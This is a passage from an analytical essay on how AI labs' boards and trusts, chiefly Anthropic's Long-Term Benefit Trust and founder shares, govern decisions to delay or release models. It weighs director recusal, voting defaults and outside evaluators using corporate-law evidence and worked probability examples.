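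Trustees serve one-year terms, and the existing trustees elect new members. They must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive, according to Morley and colleagues, so management can advise on the choice of its overseers but cannot vote on it. The law scholar Kevin Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

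### Who can overrule the Trust?

Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety commitments, argued in 2024 that the Trust might be powerless. Anthropic had acknowledged that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, but it had not disclosed how large or published the agreement. Stein-Perlman's main concern was that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or even abolish the Trust, and outsiders could not check how easily. He added that the threat alone might deter the trustees.

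Anthropic included the provision because it regarded the Trust as an experiment and wanted a way to correct mistakes. The required majority rose as the Trust gained power. Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's biggest investors, held non-voting shares, so they could not have been part of that majority.

For two years, outsiders learned little more. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) described a paper that judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of investors could end the Trust. The Trust's terms were still secret four days before Anthropic's filing, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article. Anthropic published the trust agreement as an exhibit on 26 October, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026).

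The filing confirmed that others can overrule the trustees, but the people best placed to do so have changed. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can overrule them if the employees join in. The Trust is therefore fairly safe from an outside investor angry about a delayed model, but less safe from the people who built the model, many of whom own shares. Anthropic's employees have a formal vote, while OpenAI's employees had no formal power when they helped reverse their board's decision in 2023.

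They can also vote on one of the Trust's directors. According to 凤凰网, one of the Trust's four seats is "designated". If the trustees nominate someone for that seat, or remove its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the question to the employees. The trustees can therefore fill only three of the seven seats on their own. To fill a majority, they need the committee or the employees to accept their choice for a fourth.

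Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on that committee. A listed company would normally need independent directors there, but Anthropic is exempt because the Trust controls the board, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI*. A co-founder with a large stake can help block a choice made by people selected for having no stake. If recusal belongs anywhere in Anthropic's structure, it belongs on this committee, because the question comes up rarely and it is clear who should step out.

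The employees' vote could also help safety, because researchers worried about a model might resist a bad nomination if the trustees lost interest in the mission. Morley and colleagues also write that the company and certain long-standing stockholders can enforce the trust agreement. Those parties have money at stake, so the agreement gives the public no direct representative like the attorneys general who supervise OpenAI's Foundation.

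### What the founders' share does

The co-founders' Class F share keeps 50.1% of the vote no matter how many shares Anthropic sells to the public. The founders normally use it to choose who fills the three board seats that the Trust does not control. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), if a majority of the founders cannot agree, their votes generally follow those of the Class A holders. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that the founders lose this control after 90 days with fewer than three of them at the company.

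The share has one clear benefit for safety decisions. If the board delays a model and the stock falls, outside investors can sell, but they cannot vote out the directors who chose to wait unless the founders agree. Because investors have so little voting power, the fifth condition, that a decision survives pressure afterwards, is easier to meet.

The founders, by contrast, own a great deal of stock. They are the closest allies of the financially interested directors, and the Amodeis are such directors themselves. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which Lichtenberg notes they can do without losing the vote. That would weaken their financial interest considerably but not remove it. A founder who gave away 80% of $10 billion in shares would still lose $40 million if the price fell by 2%.

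Giving shares away doesn't necessarily reduce a founder's influence either. According to Rijo, two charities that own Anthropic shares have given Dario Amodei irrevocable authority to vote those shares.

Suppliers and lenders without votes can still put pressure on directors, including those who own no stock. Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, so Anthropic might lose financing as well as sales during a long delay. The first amendment to the filing put Anthropic's commitments for computing power at $895.4 billion and its third-quarter revenue at $17 billion (Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). At that rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue.

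The share sale eased the pressure for now. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). That money gives the board more room to hold back a model than the boards of most technology companies have.

### Do the Trust's directors own stock, and what do they decide?

Anthropic describes its trustees as financially disinterested, but its account of the Trust does not require the same of the directors they elect. A director could therefore be elected by people without stock and still lose money from a delay. This matters because Anthropic itself identified pay in shares as one of the forces that align directors with investors. Paying the Trust's directors only in cash would be a simple fix, though some might still own shares they had bought themselves.

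The Trust also does not require directors to recuse themselves, so the Amodeis can argue and vote on a release that affects the value of their own shares. Anthropic's seven-member board resembles the one in the earlier example, with three members on the stockholders' side and four others, except that all seven take part.

A release decision may not have to reach these directors at all. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen "any explicit mandate" for the board to decide whether to release a powerful but potentially dangerous model. According to Stokel-Walker, OpenAI's chief executive or a designated alternative decides whether a model is safe enough to release, but the company's Safety and Security Committee has explicit authority to halt the release.

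Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL, its members are Narasimhan and Liddell, both of whom the Trust appointed. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines, so he is used to products that have to wait for test results. But neither he nor Liddell has a background in AI research. With only two members, the committee has no majority if they disagree.

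The trustees have even less to do with individual models. They have no authority over daily management and strategy under the filing, according to Popular AI. They receive advance notice of some major steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and loops thinks this notice would let them act through their directors. The Wall Street Journal article in Bilanz also described a power to block important decisions. The lawyers' account mentions only notice and the election of directors, so any blocking would probably have to come from the board.

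The Trust looks stronger on access to information. Morley and colleagues write that trustees can ask for any information or resources reasonably suited to their purpose. Anthropic can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential data or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. In its early safety policy, Anthropic also promised to share the results of dangerous-capability tests promptly with the board and the Trust, and to send them quarterly reports. The trustees wrote a closing commentary for Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), while OpenAI has yet to publish its mission report.

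### Two decisions about slowing down

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, whether or not competitors also paused. This decision matters more than any single release because it removed a rule that would have applied to many releases.

Anthropic's safety policy had required the board to approve changes after consulting the Trust. If the company followed that rule, the trustees had a chance to object but no veto. The directors they had appointed were not yet a majority of the board, so this was not a full test of the structure. Still, Anthropic dropped the commitments while the trustees kept their power to elect directors. The trustees may have agreed with the change. Someone with no shares could sincerely be convinced by the argument that a company that pauses alone can lose its influence over an industry that keeps going.

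Critics found it much less convincing. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the signatories included Judea Pearl, a pioneer of AI research, and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The statement accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February decision. If the critics are right, the problem is a strategy the founders believe in, which neither recusal nor trustees without stock would necessarily change.

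Twelve days later, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, for its next model. The delay would last at least six weeks, until January, so that Anthropic could improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

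This was a small unilateral step by a company whose filing, on Mowshowitz's reading, had treated slowing down as something the whole industry must do together. It also shows that people with very large stakes sometimes choose caution. A rule barring every shareholder from safety decisions would have excluded Amodei from this one.

The delay is weaker evidence for the Trust. Amodei announced it as chief executive, and it is unclear whether the board or the trustees took part. Management could have had several motives, including sincere worry and a wish to answer its critics soon after the share sale. The delay also lasted six weeks, half as long as the one in the earlier example, and smaller-scale research continued during it.

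Someone will soon have to decide whether security and alignment have improved enough for the training run to begin. Narasimhan and Liddell's committee would be a natural body to make that decision. If Anthropic disclosed that they had made the decision and what evidence they had seen, outsiders could begin to judge whether the Trust's directors have any effect on safety.

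## Which additions would make recusal more reliable?

Recusal works better when the remaining directors have their own staff, when managers need their approval to release a model, and when the people they might anger cannot remove them. Without these additions, recusal removes conflicted votes but leaves the other directors dependent on the same reports and open to the same pressure. It can also leave an even number of voters, who may tie.

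### Nine directors and a justified delay

The numbers in this example are invented. Nine directors vote on a delay that is justified. Six are disinterested, and each backs the delay with probability 0.6. The other three own shares, and each backs it with probability 0.2. They vote independently, and the delay needs five votes.

The chance that exactly *k* of the six disinterested directors vote for the delay is the number of ways to pick *k* people from six, multiplied by 0.6ᵏ × 0.4⁶⁻ᵏ. For four directors this is 15 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4², or 31.1%. The same formula gives 13.8% for two directors, 27.6% for three, 18.7% for five and 4.7% for six. The board can then reach five votes in several ways:

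- Five or six disinterested directors back the delay, so the shareholders' votes don't matter: 23.3%.
- Four back it, and at least one shareholder joins them: 31.1% × 48.8% = 15.2%.
- Three back it, and at least two shareholders join them: 27.6% × 10.4% = 2.9%.
- Two back it, and all three shareholders join them: 13.8% × 0.8% = 0.1%.

The total chance of a delay is just under 41.5%. It rises to 54% if the three shareholders recuse themselves and a delay needs four of the six remaining votes.

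Suppose that ties to the chief executive or poor information lower each disinterested director's probability of voting for a justified delay to 0.45. After recusal, the delay passes only 26% of the time. If the ties existed before recusal, recusal still helped, because the full board would have passed the delay only 19% of the time. But if recusal itself caused the problem, for example by removing the only people who understood the test, it cut the chance of a justified delay from 41% to 26%. With these numbers, recusal makes a justified delay less likely if it lowers the six remaining directors' individual probabilities below about 0.54.

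The rule for ties matters even more. So far, a 3–3 split has meant that the model is released. Requiring four of the six votes for a release would mean that a tie delays it.

| Who votes, and what the rule requires | Chance of delay if the six are at 0.6 | Chance if they are at 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| All nine; either side needs five votes | 41% | 19% |
| Six; a delay needs four votes | 54% | 26% |
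| Six; a release needs four votes | 82% | 56% |

The least realistic assumption is that directors vote independently. They read the same report and talk to one another, so they will tend to vote the same way. If all six always agreed, a delay would pass 60% of the time and the tie rule would make no difference. The calculation also assumes that the question reaches the board. If managers brought only half of these cases to the directors and released the other models themselves, the 82% would fall to 41%, close to the board's starting figure.

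A stricter rule would also delay some safe models. If each of the six directors had a 0.3 probability of wrongly favouring delay, they would delay a safe model 7% of the time when a delay needs four votes, and 26% of the time when a release needs four. Whether the stricter rule is worthwhile depends on how much harm a dangerous model could do and what share of the models that reach the board are dangerous.

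### Vetoes in Israel and India

Some of the best evidence on independent vetoes comes from companies with a controlling shareholder. The controller can obtain a large salary or a generous contract at the expense of the other shareholders. Independent directors are supposed to prevent this, but the controller usually appoints them.

Until 2011, Israeli companies needed the consent of only a third of minority shareholders to pay a controller or a controller's relative more than a small sum, and that consent never expired. A reform then required a majority of the minority to approve the pay every three years. In *The Effect of Minority Veto Rights on Controller Pay Tunneling*, Fried, Kamar and Yafeh (2020) studied 554 listed companies from 2008 to 2015, comparing the pay of controllers and their relatives with that of other executives, whose pay did not need the minority's consent.

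Controllers and their relatives earned 13–17% less than they would have without the reform. Of 773 approvals under the new rule, 36% came with a pay cut, about twice the rate for other kinds of approval. Rami Levy, who controlled and ran a supermarket chain, had to halve his bonus to win support. Others left their jobs, and about 50 stayed on for little or no pay.

The deadline was an important part of the reform. Fried and colleagues point out that companies normally call a shareholder vote only when they expect to win it, which makes the effect of a veto hard to measure and probably weakens it. Under the new rule, controllers had to seek shareholder approval again within three years or lose their pay. A lab could copy this by making each release approval expire after a year. Managers would then have to return to the committee, which could review all the small changes they had made to the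 model since launch.

A 2013 Indian law in effect created a recusal rule for shareholders. Listed companies need shareholders' approval for large deals with related parties, such as another company the controller owns, and shareholders connected to the related party cannot vote. *Majority-of-Minority Shareholder Voting Rights Can Reduce Expropriation* (Li, 2022) examined 348 of these votes from the first two years. In nearly 10% of them, more than a quarter of the votes cast were against the deal, compared with 0.56% of other resolutions at the same companies that drew that much opposition.

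Li also compared companies that the law was likely to affect with companies that it was unlikely to affect. The affected companies reduced their related-party deals relative to their size, and the deals they still made were associated with higher profits than before. This suggests that the vote discouraged bad deals more than good ones. Share prices rose on news that the law was more likely to pass.

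Recusal probably worked well in India because the shareholders who remained were numerous and the controller had not chosen them. A lab's board usually has neither advantage.

The studies also carry over less well because the incentives differ. Minority shareholders share in the money they refuse to pay a controller, so they have a good reason to say no. At an AI lab, minority shareholders would lose money by refusing a release, so giving them a veto over releases would be pointless. Whoever holds a safety veto should at least lose nothing by using it. Anthropic's trustees meet that test, but they don't gain anything from a refusal either, so a body like theirs would need some other motive, such as conviction, reputation or a legal duty.

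### What committees add to a buyout

When managers buy the company they run, they want a low price, but their duty is to get stockholders a high one. *Form Over Substance?* studied such buyouts between 2003 and 2009 and found that buyers offered a larger premium over the market price when the board had a special committee. The committees may not fully explain the larger premiums, since a board that takes its job seriously may both form a committee and bargain hard.

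Changes in Delaware law allow a somewhat better test. In a freezeout, a controlling stockholder buys everybody else's shares. Since a 2013 ruling, *In re MFW*, courts have deferred to the board if the buyer accepts both a special committee and a vote by the minority stockholders. Restrepo (2018), in *Judicial Deference, Procedural Protections, and Deal Outcomes in Freezeout Transactions*, found that minority votes became the norm after the ruling, but that minority stockholders did not get better prices and deals did not fail more often.

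He thinks this is because strict court review had already protected the minority, and the vote mostly replaced that protection. Evidence from an older ruling supports this explanation. In 2001, the Court of Chancery exempted freezeouts from strict review if the buyer made the offer directly to stockholders. Restrepo (2013), in *Do Different Standards of Judicial Review Affect the Gains of Minority Shareholders*, compared these deals with freezeouts by merger, which courts still reviewed strictly. After the ruling, the minority's gains in the exempt deals fell relative to the others. Both results are tentative because freezeouts are rare and buyers choose how to structure them.

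If Restrepo is right, a committee cannot replace an outsider who can examine the result. Courts almost never review model releases this way, so a lab's safety committee would lack the protection that may have mattered most in the buyouts.

Companies also drop safeguards that no longer benefit the people in control. In *Declining MOM Conditions in Freezeout Transactions and the MOOM Alternative*, Restrepo and Subramanian (2026) report that the share of freezeouts with a minority shareholder vote fell from about 80% to 45% after three court decisions in 2022 and 2023 weakened the incentive to hold one. They expect the share to recover because of Delaware's 2025 amendments. Lab directors have no similar legal incentive to recuse themselves from release decisions. A lab that wants its recusal rule to last should therefore put it in its charter or in an agreement with a regulator, where managers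 cannot quietly drop it.

### Comparing the remedies

Staff and lawyers who work only for the committee probably offer the most for the money. In the nine-director example, keeping the disinterested directors at 0.6 instead of 0.45 adds 28 percentage points after recusal, while recusal itself added only 13. The evidence is indirect because nobody has tested how separate staff affect release decisions. But Oracle's committee had its own bankers during the NetSuite purchase, and they questioned the managers' forecasts. At a lab, the committee's staff would need access to the model and the raw test results, and the committee should decide their pay and promotion. Apart from the expense, the main drawback is that the lab's testers may resent people whose job is to check their work.

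A default of no release without approval settles ties and also stops managers from avoiding a vote by staying silent, because they have to bring a model to the committee before they can launch it. OpenAI appears to have such a default already through the SSC's approval right. But a lab also has to define what needs approval, and should include its own internal use of a model. To avoid holding back safe models for long, a tied committee could order a delay of perhaps 30 days, collect more evidence and vote again.

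If conflicted directors withdrew before anyone drafted a proposal, recusal would address influence that withdrawing only from the vote misses. Insiders can gain a lot by choosing when to make a deal. *Do insiders time management buyouts and freezeouts to buy undervalued targets?* (Harford, Stanfield and Zhang, 2018) found evidence that managers and controlling shareholders time these deals for when the target is undervalued. A chief executive who sets a launch date has a similar advantage over a safety committee.

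A chief executive cannot withdraw from all of a model's development without giving up much of the job. A more practical rule would require the lab to decide, before training finishes, which tests to run, how long they will last and when the committee will hold its review. Executives who own shares could help write that schedule. They would still prefer short tests, but they couldn't tailor them to a model whose weaknesses nobody knew yet.

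Selling shares may work better than recusal because it keeps the directors' votes and knowledge. If the three shareholders in the example sold their stakes and then voted like the other six, a justified delay would pass 73% of the time. Even if selling raised their probability of backing the delay only from 0.2 to 0.4, it would pass 58% of the time, slightly more than the 54% with recusal. Recusal with the stricter default does better, at 82%, but it delays more safe models.

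Requiring directors to sell their shares could also make it harder to recruit executives, since companies often use shares to attract them. A director who has sold may still care about the company's success for other reasons, or own part of a supplier, as Altman does with Helion. A lab could start by banning share ownership only for members of its safety committee, which would affect few people, and pay them in cash.

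Publishing a record of recusals is easy, but it is a weak safeguard by itself. Experiments on conflicts of interest suggest that disclosure can make advice worse, so a record should accompany recusal, not replace it. It could list who withdrew and at what stage, who decided whether there was a conflict, and whether the committee asked for a delay. The lab could publish it a few months later, so that investors couldn't infer from a sudden recusal that a launch was in trouble. Li suggests that a large vote against a deal can hurt a controller's reputation even if the deal passes. A published vote of four to two might similarly hurt the reputations of managers who had insisted that a model was safe.

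Approval by a body that the interested side cannot remove has the strongest evidence behind it, though that evidence concerns pay and contracts. Its main drawback is that a mistaken or idle committee would also be hard to remove. Fixed terms would help, as would a rule that only a court or a state attorney general could dismiss a member early, and only for misconduct. Restrepo and Subramanian note that controllers may refuse a minority vote because activist investors could hold out for a higher price. In Restrepo's earlier study, however, such votes did not cause noticeably more deals to fail.

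### Lost experts, slow decisions and tiny boards

Excluding people who know the model may make the remaining directors less cautious, as seems to have happened on FDA committees when Congress removed scientists with industry ties. Letting a recused expert answer questions before leaving works for facts about the model but less well for judgment, because an expert who has left can't point out that the others have misunderstood a test.

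Slower decisions are a real disadvantage when a competitor may launch first, but the committee's staff can avoid part of the delay by starting work while the lab is still testing. The rule also shouldn't stop managers from withdrawing a model or tightening a filter immediately, because making them wait for a committee meeting would delay the decisions the rule was meant to protect.

Very small boards are harder to fix. Suppose recusal leaves only two directors, each with a 0.6 probability of voting to delay a model. They will delay it 36% of the time if a delay needs both votes, and 84% of the time if a release needs both votes. The smaller the group, the more the outcome depends on the default when directors disagree, and the less it depends on the directors themselves. Anthropic's safety and risk committee has only two members, and the OpenAI Foundation has only two directors who do not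 sit on the PBC's board. Both companies could name substitutes before anyone knows which model they will judge.

### Outside evaluators

A government or an outside auditor could check the board's judgment, or make the decision in its place. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three proposals before Congress, none of which has become law:

- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or public use. The Commerce Secretary could block a release.
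- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the checking.
- The FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organisations, but sets no binding federal safety standards.

Any of these three would let the government block a dangerous release, so a conflicted board would no longer make the final decision. The SAFE AI Act would also cover models that a company uses only internally, like the one mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, apart from emergency orders to halt a model. External auditors may arrive much sooner, because the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire them.

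Legislation based on Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* would include testing, auditing and evaluators who work inside the labs. Amodei had earlier proposed giving such evaluators "employee-like access", and Anthropic has begun working with them. They could solve much of the information problem if they can report directly to the directors or a regulator. Anthropic's commitment is voluntary for now, so the company could presumably end it.

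Companies with money at stake also try to influence the rules for outside checks. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects to giving Amodei so much influence over the pace of AI when his company is winning the race. Lawmakers should treat Amodei's proposals much as a board should treat a presentation from an executive who owns shares in the company. His interest doesn't make the proposals wrong, and several of them would restrict Anthropic.

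Regulators can have conflicts too. The US government buys AI systems and wants American companies to stay ahead of China, so it may not want to delay a leading model. Individual officials can also have ties to the companies. Under the SAFE AI Act, CAISI could limit how fast companies' models improve. Paul Christiano's recusal at CAISI covers OpenAI matters and model evaluations. An industry-wide limit would not clearly fall under either, although it would affect OpenAI as much as any company.
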